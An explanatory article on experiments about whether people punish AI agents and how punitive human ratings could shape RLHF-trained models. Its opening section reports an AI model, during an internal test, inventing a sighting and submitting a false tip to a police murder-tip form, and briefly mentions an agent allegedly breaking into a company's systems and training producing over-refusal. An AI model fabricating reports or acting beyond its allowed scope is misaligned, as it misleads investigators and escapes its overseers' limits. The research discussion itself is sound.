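# Do people punish AI agents, and what does punishment do to the human feedback that trains them?

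## What counts as punishing an AI, and how do human ratings train one?

In experiments on cooperation, punishment means giving up something of one's own to make a wrongdoer worse off. Psychologists and economists have studied it for decades with small games played for real money, and some now run these games with an AI as the wrongdoer. The results matter for AI training because developers train many systems on human ratings. A person who gives an answer a low rating out of anger is also supplying training data, which may change how a later version of the model behaves.

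No known study has measured the whole chain from a punitive motive to a changed model. Some experiments show how people treat an AI after a *moral lapse*, meaning an act or answer that breaks a moral norm, such as an unfair split of money or a lie. Other research examines what raters do. A few of the links that nobody has observed directly can be derived from the mathematics of training.

### A false tip in Philadelphia

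At 11:27 p.m. on July 18, 2026, Anthropic's language model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders. The model wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," and made up a sighting of someone near the street named on the page. According to 102.5 The Bone's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), an ABC News story on a radio station's site, Anthropic had set the model to make up example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out. Its instructions barred logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out sending forms.

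The tip landed in the spam folder, and no homicide investigator received it. Anthropic found the incident on September 28 and told the police in early October, a delay that the department called "unacceptable". Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting a sensitive form on a real website as one of four kinds of unintended action, and describes the real-world impact of the known cases as "minimal". In a statement quoted in Landymore's *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (2026), the department acknowledged that its own safeguards had limited the damage, but said this did not make it less serious for an AI to pose as a person with knowledge of a homicide. Much of the disagreement over how harshly to treat an AI is likewise between those who judge the harm done, as Anthropic did, and those who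 judge the wrongness of the act, as the police did.

The police told the company to strengthen its safeguards. A company is the usual target, and it has money and a reputation to lose. When an OpenAI agent allegedly broke into the systems of the start-up Hugging Face at about the same time, the resulting lawsuit named OpenAI. The people who wrote the instructions could also face consequences, since a ban on sending forms would have covered this case. The model owns nothing that a court could take, but its maker can change it. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic was modifying the model's training to make further misbehavior less likely.

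Outsiders could not punish the model itself in this case because the lapse happened in an internal test. Chatbot users, however, can punish a model directly by pressing a thumbs-down button or giving a low score, without going through the company's lawyers or customers.

Whether a bad rating counts as punishment depends on the definition. *Punishment* (Raihani and Bshary, 2019), a review of the human evidence, begins with a classic three-part definition. A cheat does something that lowers a partner's payoff. The partner then accepts a temporary loss to reduce the cheat's payoff. Finally, the cheat cooperates more in later dealings, and the punisher comes out ahead. A thumbs-down fits this definition only partly. The user loses only a second or two. The rating lowers a number in a dataset, and it is an open question whether that leaves the model worse off in any sense that matters. The change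 in later behavior fits ratings fairly well, since developers collect them to change the model.

Some researchers count withholding a benefit from a cheat as punishment, even if it costs the punisher nothing. Raihani and Bshary require a cost to the punisher. They argue that withholding a benefit is easy to explain, and that the real puzzle is why people harm others at their own expense. Their narrower definition, *costly punishment*, is worth keeping for AI too. It excludes most ratings. A rating can still be punitive in motive if the person gives it to make the model suffer for what it did, but we can't tell the motive from the rating alone.

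People cooperate less with partners they believe to be machines than with partners they believe to be human. Researchers call this the *machine penalty*. It resembles punishment but is different, because it can appear before the machine has done anything.

### The games behind the evidence

Experiments on costly punishment mostly use one of three games. The sums in the examples are illustrative, and experimenters vary them.

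In the *ultimatum game*, a proposer receives $10 and offers part of it to a responder. If the responder accepts, each keeps the agreed share. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. Someone who cares only about money would accept an offer of $1, because a dollar is better than nothing. Refusing it costs the responder $1 and the proposer $9. Experimenters record how often people refuse each offer, or the smallest offer a person will accept. They usually interpret refusal as *second-party punishment*, which is punishment by the person who was wronged.

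This reading is open to doubt. Refusing also removes an $8 gap between the players, so someone who simply dislikes being behind would refuse too. Raihani and Bshary cite work by Yamagishi and colleagues in which people's tendency to refuse unfair offers was unrelated to how prosocially they behaved in other games. If refusers were upholding a fairness norm that they followed themselves, we would expect the two to be related.

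The *third-party punishment game* adds an observer who loses nothing when one player treats another unfairly. Ann receives $10 and gives Bob $1, and Bob has no say in the split. Carol watches and has $5 of her own. Each dollar she spends on punishment takes $3 from Ann. If Carol spends $2, Ann drops from $9 to $3, Carol drops from $5 to $3, and Bob still has his $1. The amount Carol spends measures how much an uninvolved person will give up to punish a wrong done to someone else.

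Carol, though, started $4 behind Ann and finished level with her. In most laboratory games the fine is larger than the fee, and Raihani and Bshary point out that this lets people punish for competitive reasons, to catch up with or overtake the target. An experimenter could remove this advantage by making the fee equal to the fine, so that punishing left the gap unchanged.

How people judge a punisher also depends on whether the punisher was the victim. In five studies with 1,010 participants, Heffner and FeldmanHall (2019), in *Why we don't always punish*, found that people regarded third parties who punished as relatively more moral and preferred them as partners, but did not respond this way to victims who punished. An observer who fines an AI in front of other people may therefore be doing so to improve their own reputation, which is one reason to keep the choices in these games anonymous.

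In the *public goods game*, the lapse is failing to contribute to a group. Four players start with $10 each and decide how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally, so each dollar contributed returns 50 cents to the contributor and gains the group a net dollar. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends with $20. If three do and the fourth contributes nothing, the $30 pot doubles to $60 and each player receives $15. The free rider then has $25, while the others have $15 each.

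In the version with punishment, players then see what the others contributed and may spend money to fine them. If each of the three contributors spends $1 to fine the free rider $3, the free rider falls to $16 and each contributor falls to $14. Punishment reduces the four players' total from $70 to $58, and the group recovers the lost $12 only if contributions rise in later rounds. The game therefore measures both people's willingness to punish and the effect of punishment on the group.

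That effect varies a great deal. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay and Rand (2025) varied 14 features of the game across 360 conditions and collected 147,618 decisions from 7,100 participants. The features interacted. For example, how much a longer game made punishment more effective depended on whether the players could communicate. A result from a single version of the game, with people or with an AI in the group, is therefore weak evidence that punishment works in general.

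Requiring punishment to have a cost also has a practical reason. When people pay to fine someone and get nothing back, it is easier to tell that they wanted to punish. Heffner and FeldmanHall ran an experiment without such a cost, in which 150 online participants received splits of a dollar from what they believed was another player. If the other player kept 90 cents and gave them 10, participants could reverse the split, or leave the other player's 90 cents alone and take some compensation. When the compensation was tiny, most people reversed the split, but this was also the way to make the most money, so the choice reveals little about any wish to punish. When full compensation was on offer, the share choosing to punish fell by almost 50 percentage points, and punishment was no longer the favored response.

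The same experiment suggests that people punish more when their only alternative is to do nothing than when they have another way to put things right. Raihani and Bshary suspect that this inflates rates of punishment in laboratory games generally, since people outside the laboratory often withhold help from a wrongdoer or walk away. Feedback buttons can limit people's options in the same way. A user who wanted an apology or a corrected answer may find only a thumbs-down to press. Some low ratings probably reflect such wishes, though neither paper tested ratings of AI.

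Unlike a human player, an AI in one of these games has no money of its own, so the experimenter must decide who loses money when the AI is fined and what to tell the players about it. Experiments have to test whether people still pay to punish under those conditions.

### From a rating to a trained model

The standard way to train a model on human judgments is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. It begins with a human rater comparing two answers to the same prompt. Suppose the prompt asks a model to try out a police tip form. In answer A, the model invents a sighting and submits it. In answer B, the model stops and explains that submitting the form would give investigators false information. The rater chooses B. Records of such choices are called *preference data*. In its basic form, each record contains the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected one, but not the rater's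 reasons or how strongly the rater felt.

Training takes far more judgments than people could supply, so developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to stand in for the raters. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score, which is higher for answers that raters would tend to choose.

The *Bradley-Terry model*, a formula that dates from 1952, connects these numbers to human choices. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets it out, every item $i$ has a hidden strength $p_i > 0$, and a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $p_i = e^{r_i}$ allows the score $r_i$ to be any number, positive or negative. For two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ to a prompt $x$, the formula becomes

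$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent. A lead of 1 point gives about 73 percent, a lead of 2 about 88 percent, and a lead of 3 about 95 percent. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to both doesn't change it, and a score of minus 4 has no meaning by itself.

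Developers fit the reward model by adjusting it to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. Each record adds a loss equal to the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice. If the rater chose B and the reward model already scores B 2 points above A, the loss is about 0.13. If it scores B 2 points below A, the loss is about 2.13, and the adjustment is much stronger. When many raters judge the same pair, the gap between the scores settles where the predicted probabilities match the split in the vote. If 90 in 100 choose B, the best-fitting gap is the natural logarithm of 90/10, or about 2.2 points.

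The formula treats disagreement between raters as noise around one true strength per answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes this as a useful approximation that often works well. It fits somewhat less well for moral lapses, where people differ on principle. If half the raters choose A and half choose B, the best-fitting gap between the two answers' strengths is zero, the same as if every rater had been indifferent and tossed a coin.

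The last step trains the model that people will actually use. In this setting its name is the *policy*, which means the model seen as a probability distribution over possible answers. Developers want answers with high scores, and they also want the policy to stay near its starting point. The goal, as *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) states it, is to find the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

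$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

averaged over prompts. The first term is the average score of the policy's answers. The second is a charge for moving away from the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the model as it was before this step. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and $\beta$ sets the price per unit of that distance. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024) gives the reason for the charge, which is to prevent the policy from deviating too much from the reference. The reward model is an imitation of the raters, and its scores are least trustworthy for answers unlike any that they saw.

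Suppose the starting model gives answers A and B half the time each, and the reward model scores B 2 points higher. Moving to 90 percent B raises the average score by 0.8 and produces a divergence of about 0.37. The penalty is $\beta$ times the divergence. With $\beta$ at 1, the penalty is about 0.37, less than the gain. With $\beta$ at 4, it is about 1.47, more than the gain, so training would produce a smaller shift. The same ratings can therefore change a model a lot or a little depending on $\beta$, a setting raters don't see.

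A thumbs-down, like a score from 1 to 7, is *pointwise feedback*, which judges one answer without comparing it to another. A thumbs-down doesn't show what a better answer would have looked like. Scores, however, can record severity, which a simple comparison can't. Two raters who both prefer B to A leave identical preference data, even if one is furious about the false tip and the other is only mildly put off. If they scored A out of 7 instead, one might give it a 1 and the other a 4.

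Comparisons can still reflect a rater's harshness when the answer containing a lapse is also useful. Suppose one answer gives complete and correct help with a tax return but includes a small lie, and the alternative is a polite refusal. A rater who picks the refusal has decided that the lie outweighs all the help. Enough choices like this could teach a model *over-refusal*, the habit of refusing requests it should answer or giving watered-down answers to them. How far rater bias moves the scores and the policy depends on details of the formula and the data.

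### How heavy is too heavy?

Claiming that people over-penalize AI requires a standard for the right penalty. At least three standards are in use, and the same rating can be too harsh by one and fair by another.

The *human-parity standard* is the penalty a person would get for the same act. It suits experiments because a researcher can give two groups the same story and change only whether the wrongdoer is a human or an AI. But readers may assume different intents for the same act. They will probably suppose that a man who sends the police an invented sighting meant to mislead them or wanted attention, whereas Claude Haiku 4.5 was carrying out a made-up exercise on a random webpage. If people judge the two differently, they may be biased, or they may be responding to a difference in intent that they had to infer from the story.

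Under the *instruction standard*, the right penalty is the one the rating guidelines call for. If the guidelines call for a two-point deduction for a fabricated claim, a rater who deducts five has over-penalized, regardless of what penalty a human would have received for the same act. This is the easiest standard to apply when the guidelines cover the case, but sometimes they don't. In the case of the Philadelphia tip, a rater who had only the list of prohibitions that Anthropic gave the model would have to decide whether a false tip counts as "destructive", and one who read the list literally might not penalize it.

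Under the *corrective standard*, the right penalty is the one that would best fix the behavior. Many studies of human players report that they contribute more after others punish them, but Raihani and Bshary argue that in some of these studies the players may only have been matching the rest of the group's contributions. In two-player experiments that account for such matching, punishment had no additional effect on whether cheats cooperated. Some studies even found that people cooperated less after a punishment. Raihani and Bshary explain that people tend to see punishment as morally dubious, so it destroys any existing goodwill.

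Resentment and retaliation have no obvious counterpart in the fitting of a reward model, so these findings do not carry over directly to AI training. A heavy penalty could still backfire there, because a model that should have learned to stop inventing sightings might learn to avoid forms altogether. A light penalty might leave the lapse in place, especially if it is rare and few raters see it. Finding the best corrective penalty would mean training models under different penalties, then counting each model's remaining lapses and the harmless requests it refuses.

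*Punitive bias* is a systematic tendency to deduct more points for a lapse than a chosen standard warrants. That standard could be what a person would lose for the same lapse, what the rating guidelines call for, or what would best correct the model. If those deductions are three, five and two points respectively, a rater who takes off four is too harsh by the first and third standards but too lenient by the second. One severe rating does not establish punitive bias, because raters make errors in both directions and some errors cancel out. A low average rating does not establish it either, until someone has specified which standard applies.

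## Do people pay to punish an AI that acts unfairly?

People do pay their own money to punish machines. Eng and Yam (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Machines Are Capable of Harm*, compared reactions to unfair machines and unfair humans in experiments with more than 6,000 participants. According to Dolan (2026), in *We'll pay to get revenge on an algorithm*, people got about as angry with an algorithm as with a human wrongdoer and retaliated about as often. If an AI should get the same penalty as a person, this gives no sign of punitive bias. But the retaliation finding covers only how often people punished, so the sums they took away from algorithms and humans could still be very different.

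### A less satisfying punishment

Dolan explains that people judge minds along two dimensions. *Agency* is the ability to think, plan and act on purpose, and *experience* is the capacity to feel things such as pain, pleasure and fear. Someone who credits a machine with agency but not experience can blame it for an unfair act and still doubt that it minds losing money. Eng and Yam therefore expected people to punish machines but to get less *justice satisfaction*, the feeling that a punishment has set things right.

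Eng and Yam's pilot study found that people regarded machines as capable of wrongdoing and punished them for it. In Study 1, people felt less satisfied that justice had been done after punishing a machine than after punishing a human. Studies 2 and 3 reproduced only some of these findings, and Eng and Yam conclude that punishing a machine does not consistently restore a sense of justice the way punishing a human does. The difference in satisfaction may be real but too small to show up in every sample, or it may depend on details that varied between the studies.

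Study 4 tested two explanations for the lower satisfaction. One is that punishment tells wrongdoers that they did wrong, which fails if they can't understand the message. The other is that punishment is retribution, which requires the wrongdoer to suffer. A machine may be unable to understand or suffer, but Dolan reports that its response to punishment, such as sounding hurt or promising fairer offers, can strengthen people's sense of justice. A hurt reply suggests suffering, and a promise suggests that the machine understood the message. These replies match the two explanations only loosely, because a machine that sounds hurt has also shown that it registered the punishment.

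People want a response from human wrongdoers too. *Examining Consequentialist Punishment Motives in One-Shot Social Dilemmas* describes earlier research in which people found punishment more satisfying when the wrongdoer gave them feedback than when they heard nothing. People may therefore find punishing machines unsatisfying partly because the machines don't respond. A developer could add a one-line reply without changing how the machine divides money, and the punisher couldn't tell from the message alone whether its behavior had changed.

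People who are unsatisfied after punishing a machine might also turn their aggression on human bystanders. Eng and Yam examined this possibility in a supplementary study.

### Who loses when a machine loses money?

When a player in an ultimatum game refuses a program's offer of $1 out of $10, the experimenter's rules determine who, if anyone, loses the other $9. If the program's earnings go to nobody, the refusal leaves the money in the research budget. If the program plays on behalf of a person, the refusal takes $9 from that person. If the instructions don't say where the earnings go, players have to guess, and they may disagree about whether refusing takes money from anyone.

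If nobody would have received the $9, refusing the offer isn't costly punishment in the strict sense, because it makes no one else worse off unless the program itself can lose something. But it may be clearer evidence of anger than refusing a human's offer, because there is no richer player to envy. If a person collects the program's earnings, the refusal could also come from envy of that person or anger at whoever sent the program.

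In an influential early experiment in 2003, Alan Sanfey and colleagues had 19 people play the ultimatum game. The players refused offers of $1 or $2 out of $10 more often when they believed the offers came from a human than when they believed they came from a computer. A common interpretation is that people object to the intention behind a low offer as well as its size, and that the players saw no intention behind the computer's offers.

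Later experiments produced conflicting results on whether people treat AI more harshly than humans. Ozkes and Hanaki (2024), in *Ultimatum bargaining*, found that people generally treated human and algorithmic opponents alike, whether the algorithm imitated human behavior, maximized its gains or came with no explanation. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, summarize two experiments from 2025 that found harsher treatment of AI. In their summary, Dvorak and colleagues found that people raised the lowest offer they would accept when a language model made the offer. Borthakur and colleagues found that people were more likely to refuse a disadvantageous offer from an AI than from a human, and reported more negative emotions after unfair AI offers.

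Some of this disagreement may arise because the studies differ in who earns the money. In the experiment by Dvorak and colleagues, the language model made decisions for a human partner, so a person stood to gain from a low offer. Niszczota and Antoniou note that people sometimes use machines to deflect blame for a bad offer. A responder who suspects this may refuse the offer in order to punish the person using the machine.

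Ozkes and Hanaki varied who received the algorithm's earnings, and participants were more willing to forgo higher payoffs when the earnings went to a human. On its own, this could mean that participants wanted to hurt that person and rejected more offers, or that they wanted to help and offered more. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, cite the result as evidence that people may respond more favorably to an AI when a human benefits from its earnings. On that interpretation, participants gave up the extra money to help a person rather than to punish an algorithm.

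An experimenter could separate these motives by keeping the low offer fixed and varying who makes it and who gets the rest of the money. The rest could go to nobody, to the person who delegated the decision, or to an uninvolved charity. If people refused more often only when the delegator would get it, they would be punishing the delegator.

People may also refuse an offer because they want to teach the AI. In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool found that people training an AI gave up money in an ultimatum game to make the AI fairer. Researchers who use refusals to measure punishment therefore have to control what players believe the AI will learn from a refusal.

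### Is it more acceptable to refuse an AI's offer?

People may refuse an AI's offer more readily if they expect others to approve of the refusal. Niszczota and Antoniou measured such expectations by asking participants to rate how socially appropriate an action was. Participants could earn a bonus if their rating matched the most common one in their group, so the ratings reflect what people think others consider acceptable, which may differ from their own opinion.

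In the ultimatum game experiment, 1,505 Americans from a representative sample rated how appropriate it was for a human responder to refuse each possible offer, from 0 to 10 out of 10. Some rated refusals of offers chosen by a human proposer, while others rated refusals of offers chosen by a language model to which the proposer had handed the decision. Overall, participants considered it more appropriate to refuse the model's offers than the human's.

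This difference was statistically significant only for offers of 6 or more, which favor the person refusing, although Niszczota and Antoniou had predicted it would be largest for stingy offers. For offers of 6 or more, refusing the model was rated 0.12 to 0.17 points more acceptable than refusing a human, on a scale from minus 1 to plus 1. For offers of 5 or less, no difference was statistically significant, and people considered it about equally acceptable to turn down an insulting offer from a human or a model. Turning down a good offer doesn't punish unfairness, so a simpler explanation is that people think no one is obliged to accept a machine's offer.

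A companion experiment used the *dictator game*, in which one player divides the money and the other has no say. A representative British sample of 1,153 people rated how appropriate each possible division was. They considered an even split the most appropriate choice for both a human and a language model acting on a person's behalf. But they rated the model's choice as less appropriate than the identical human choice for eight of the eleven possible splits, including the even one. The difference for the even split was about 0.20 points, roughly as large as for any of the selfish splits, and it was smaller on average for splits that favored the recipient. This looks more like unease about a machine dividing the money at all than a special objection to a machine being selfish.

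Niszczota and Antoniou report that people judged a model's low offers more harshly than a human's when the recipient could do nothing about them. When the recipient could refuse, however, people considered refusing a low offer no more appropriate if it came from a model than if it came from a human. Disapproval of a machine's selfishness is therefore weak evidence that people will pay more to punish it than to punish a human.

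The ultimatum game experiment also reversed the roles, with a language model refusing a human's offer on someone's behalf. People considered this no less appropriate overall than a refusal by a human. They seem to accept a machine enforcing fairness, though they are less comfortable with one dividing the money.

### Punishing the person who took an AI's advice

When a person acts selfishly on an AI's advice, others could blame the machine and go easier on the person. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) tested this with real money. First, 60 people chose between keeping 100 points and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a carbon-offset charity. Before choosing, some read advice written by either a person or the language model GPT-4, which recommended either the selfish or the generous choice.

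Then 633 evaluators, a representative American sample, received 70 points each and could spend up to 20 of them on fines. Each point spent took 3 points from the decision-maker. The evaluators knew where the advice came from and what it recommended, but did not see its wording. At the end, the experimenters drew 10 percent of the evaluators at random and carried out one decision from each.

Evaluators spent an average of 5.4 points to punish a selfish person who had received no advice. They spent 4.3 points if the person had followed selfish advice, and 6.1 if the person had ignored generous advice. It made almost no difference whether the advice came from an AI or a human. After selfish advice, evaluators spent an average of 4.33 points when an AI had written it and 4.35 when a human had. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference is about -0.3 to 0.3 points, so an effect large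 enough to matter in practice is unlikely.

However, evaluators held selfish people more responsible when those people had followed an AI's advice than when they had followed a human's, even though the evaluators paid for the same fines in both cases. This is a reason for caution with the many studies that ask people how much they blame an AI without charging them for a harsh answer.

The evaluators also spent about 2 points fining people who had made the generous choice, so some people will evidently pay to take money from others who have done nothing selfish. Researchers studying unfair AI therefore need a fair AI for comparison, or they will mistake this background level of fining for a response to unfairness. The difference between the selfish and generous cases is also hard to attribute wholly to fairness, because a selfish decision-maker started 30 points ahead of the evaluator and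 a generous one started 10 points behind. Evaluators may have fined selfish decision-makers more partly to catch up.

### Fewer rewards and hardly any fines

People can also treat a machine worse without fining it, by being less generous to it. Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025), in *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, measured both responses in public goods games with nearly 2,000 people. In each of 20 rounds, four players received 20 units each, worth 10 cents, and the experimenters multiplied whatever went into the common pot by 1.6. In some versions, a player could then pay 4 units to give another player 12 or to take 12 away.

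Every player was human. The experimenters correctly told some groups that all their partners were human, and falsely told others that all three partners were machines, described as "computer programs that make decisions". Real machines may play differently from people and so provoke a different response. With only human players, a difference between the groups should come from what players believed. Anyone who fined a "machine" was unknowingly taking money from a person.

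In the basic game, players contributed between 2.4 and 4.0 units less per round when they believed their partners were machines. This machine penalty persisted when Makovi and colleagues let players see each other's contributions, and when they added either rewards or fines. The table shows how often players rewarded or fined someone when they had the chance.

| Option | Partners believed to be human | Partners believed to be machines |
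|---|---:|---:|
| Reward, with only rewards available | 73% | 47% |
| Reward, with both options available | 46% | 31% |
| Fine, with only fines available | 2% | about 4% |
| Fine, with both options available | 3% | about 4% |

The fines were too rare to show whether people fined supposed machines more often than supposed humans. A rate of 2 percent is about 5 fines in the 240 opportunities each group had over the whole game. Makovi and colleagues could not test the difference because their statistical model of the fines did not converge on stable estimates. A few players who fined often could have produced a gap of this size.

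The difference in rewards is much larger, and the model confirmed it. When only rewards were available, players in a typical group gave 176 rewards to partners they believed to be human. At the rate they rewarded supposed machines, they would have given about 113. The 63 missing rewards would have been worth 756 units to their recipients, or about 95 cents per player, compared with an average bonus of $4.21. When only fines were available, the rise from about 5 fines to about 10 cost each player less than 8 cents. On these figures, withheld rewards cost players roughly twelve times as much as added fines.

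Withholding a reward is not costly punishment, because the player who does it saves 4 units. That saving is one reason to expect it more often than costly punishment. It also needs no justification, and the other player can't easily tell whether it expresses disapproval or indifference. An experimenter who recorded only the fines would conclude that people treated the supposed machines almost the same as humans. Preference data doesn't distinguish withholding a reward from punishing, because a rater who withholds a win from one answer gives that win to the other.

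The missing rewards may not reflect hostility to machines. Players contributed less in groups with supposed machines, so there was less generosity to reward, and the model didn't adjust for how much each recipient had contributed. Even if the small gap in fines is real, it could likewise arise because there was more stinginess to punish. To isolate the effect of the label, an analyst would have to compare how players treated supposed humans and supposed machines that had contributed the same amount.

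When players could choose between rewarding and fining, the machine penalty disappeared. The confidence interval for the gap ran from 1.5 units in favor of supposed machines to 2.3 units in favor of supposed humans. Makovi and colleagues tentatively explain this by patterns they noticed after collecting the data. When partners could only give rewards, players who believed their partners were machines tended to contribute less after receiving two or three rewards, as if to test how little they could get away with giving. Players didn't do this when their partners could also fine them. If this explanation is right, fines worked mainly as a threat, since players hardly ever used them.

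### Worse terms for an AI that has done nothing wrong

Godazgar and colleagues studied how people treat an AI when bargaining. They put 2,234 people into groups of three, which had to divide 12 points in each of ten rounds. Any two players could agree on a division, with or without the third, and the points lost value as time passed. Each player saw the other two labelled as "Human" or "AI" but did not know their own label. Every player was again human, but only about 9 percent said afterwards that they had doubted whether the AI players were really AI.

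In groups with both labels, AI-labelled players earned an average of 72.5 pence per round, about 18 percent less than the 87.9 pence earned by human-labelled players. Human-labelled players who faced one opponent of each kind already favoured the human-labelled one in their first proposal, offering them an average of 3.3 points and the AI-labelled one 2.4. AI-labelled players were also left out of the final deal more often, but about 71 percent of the gap came from smaller payoffs in the deals they joined. They earned less even in deals that all three players accepted.

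This is worse treatment, but it isn't punishment in the sense used here. Punishment responds to a lapse, and a player who makes a low offer in the first round has no lapse to respond to. A low offer also doesn't require a sacrifice, because the points the AI doesn't get go to someone else, often the proposer. Some players may have been retaliating in later rounds for an earlier offer, but then we would expect the gap to change as grievances built up, and Godazgar and colleagues found little evidence of systematic change over the ten rounds.

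To measure how much people punish unfairness, a study needs to include fair players as well as unfair ones. Suppose people give a fair AI 1 point less than a fair human, and an unfair AI 1 point less than an unfair human. Unfairness then reduces what the AI and the human receive by the same amount, and the 1-point gap between them is a general penalty for being a machine. If the study included only unfair players, that penalty would look like harsher punishment of AI.

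Godazgar and colleagues also varied who the AI was playing for. Some participants read that their group might include AI agents. Others read that some players might have delegated their decisions to an AI, which implies that a person would receive the AI's earnings. The gap was 16.0 pence under the first description and 14.8 pence under the second. This suggests that having a human beneficiary does little to protect an AI player from poor terms, although the data don't rule out a reduction of up to about 8 pence, roughly half the gap.

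In *Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) found no significant effect of labelling a player as an AI rather than a human. They had 236 people play ten rounds of a public goods game in groups of three humans and one simple program. Some participants read that the program was a human, and others that it was an AI. Depending on the condition, the program gave everything, gave nothing or matched the group's previous average. People's contributions followed what the group as a whole had given. The estimates rule out an effect of the label larger than about 4 tokens out of the 100 each player received per round.

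However, players had no way to single out the program. They saw only the group's total contribution, and the game had no fines or rewards. A participant who suspected the AI of giving nothing could retaliate only by contributing less, which would also hurt the two other humans. Even the program's actual strategy made little difference to how people behaved. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an AI label doesn't disrupt cooperation in an anonymous group, but it can't show whether people would punish an AI they had caught free riding.

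Mutzner and colleagues' result also does not contradict the machine penalty that Makovi and colleagues found, because that penalty appeared when players believed that all three of their partners were machines. In an exploratory comparison in the same study, groups told that only one or two of the other players were machines cooperated just as much as groups who believed that everyone was human. Mutzner and colleagues used one program among three humans, a mix in which the earlier experiment had also found no penalty.

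A machine's behavior can also change how people treat it. Godazgar and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Wang and colleagues in which language-model agents overcame the machine penalty when they acted fairly, but not selfishly or altruistically. They also cite research, including a 2023 study by Makovi and others, in which shared norms of cooperation reduced the differences between human and machine partners.

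In the bargaining game, players clearly penalised the AI even when only one of the three players was labelled as an AI. They could see which opponent was the AI and offer it less without hurting anyone else. This may explain why the label mattered there and not in the anonymous group, though no experiment has varied only the ability to single out the AI. Chatbot users are in much the same position, since they know which answer came from the AI and can give it a low rating without hurting anyone else in the conversation.

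## Do people judge an AI's lapse more harshly than a human's?

In bargaining games, people give up money to punish an AI. Blaming an AI, or saying it acted wrongly, requires no such sacrifice. These judgments can be a poor guide to fines, as in the advice experiment by Leib and colleagues. But a thumbs-down also requires almost no sacrifice, so the judgments may predict ratings better than fines do.

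Psychologists usually ask people about wrongness, blame or outrage. *Wrongness* is a judgment of an act, *blame* is a judgment of whoever did it, and *outrage* is anger about the act. The same person can answer them differently. For example, someone might consider the false tip in Philadelphia as wrong as a teenager's prank call but blame the model less because it was carrying out a task its maker had set.

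Most of the evidence comes from studies that apply the human-parity standard to short written stories, in which the wrongdoer is a human for some participants and a machine for others. But the participants only read the stories, so the machine has done nothing to them.

### Accidents that hurt someone

The clearest cases of harsher judgment involve accidents. In *How Humans Judge Machines*, Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues (2021) made dozens of comparisons with 5,904 people in the US, 150 to 200 in each condition. In four of their stories, a supermarket's driver or driverless car has an accident. A pedestrian or a dog runs into the vehicle's path, or the vehicle swerves to avoid a falling tree and injures a pedestrian or a dog on the sidewalk.

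Participants judged the human driver's action as more morally correct, liked the driver more and were more likely to say they would have done the same. They also considered the accident more harmful when the car drove itself. That difference was small in most stories but large when the swerving vehicle injured a pedestrian, even though both versions described the same injury.

People also judged an algorithm more harshly than a politician for a failed gamble to save everyone from a tsunami, although they saw the two decisions as equally intentional. They judged the politician more favorably even when the gamble succeeded, so they weren't only penalizing failure. Hidalgo and colleagues suggest that people give a human credit for trying to do the right thing, but see a machine that tries and fails as defective.

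Two other driving experiments, summarized in Stuart and Kneer's *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), found a similar pattern. In Liu and Du's experiment, people blamed an AI driver more than a human driver when harm resulted, and in Hong's, this gap grew with the amount of harm. Hidalgo and colleagues note that some earlier research found more blame for human drivers. The drivers in that research had made mistakes, whereas Hidalgo and colleagues used stories in which a pedestrian, a dog or a falling tree caused the accident. People seem to excuse a human driver for a crash that was hard to avoid, but not for one caused by the driver's error. They are slower to excuse a machine, even when something else caused the crash.

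The evidence is weaker for dilemmas in which every choice harms someone. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone diverts it toward one. PsyPost's *New scientific findings highlight the complexity of moral judgments of AI agents* describes an experiment in which people considered an AI's decision no more wrong than a human's but blamed the AI more. They did not blame the AI more in the footbridge version, in which someone can stop the trolley only by pushing a person into its path. An earlier experiment had found that people blamed robots for failing to divert the trolley and humans for diverting it. Hidalgo and colleagues repeated that experiment with 200 people and found only a slight, statistically insignificant difference in the same direction.

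### Discrimination, insults and plagiarism

People tend to judge machines less harshly than humans for treating someone unfairly. Hidalgo and colleagues described a new manager or algorithm that never selected Hispanic, African American or Asian job candidates, even when they were as qualified as the others. Similar stories concerned college admissions, pay raises and policing. Participants judged the humans' actions as less moral than the machines', and in several stories as more harmful. The differences were fairly small and were largest in college admissions. Participants also judged a songwriter who plagiarized lyrics slightly more harshly than an AI that did the same.

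Participants judged the algorithms less harshly on moral grounds, but even in the discrimination stories they preferred not to replace the human with an algorithm. A user could likewise find an AI's lapse less immoral than a person's and still give the AI a low rating because they would rather deal with a person.

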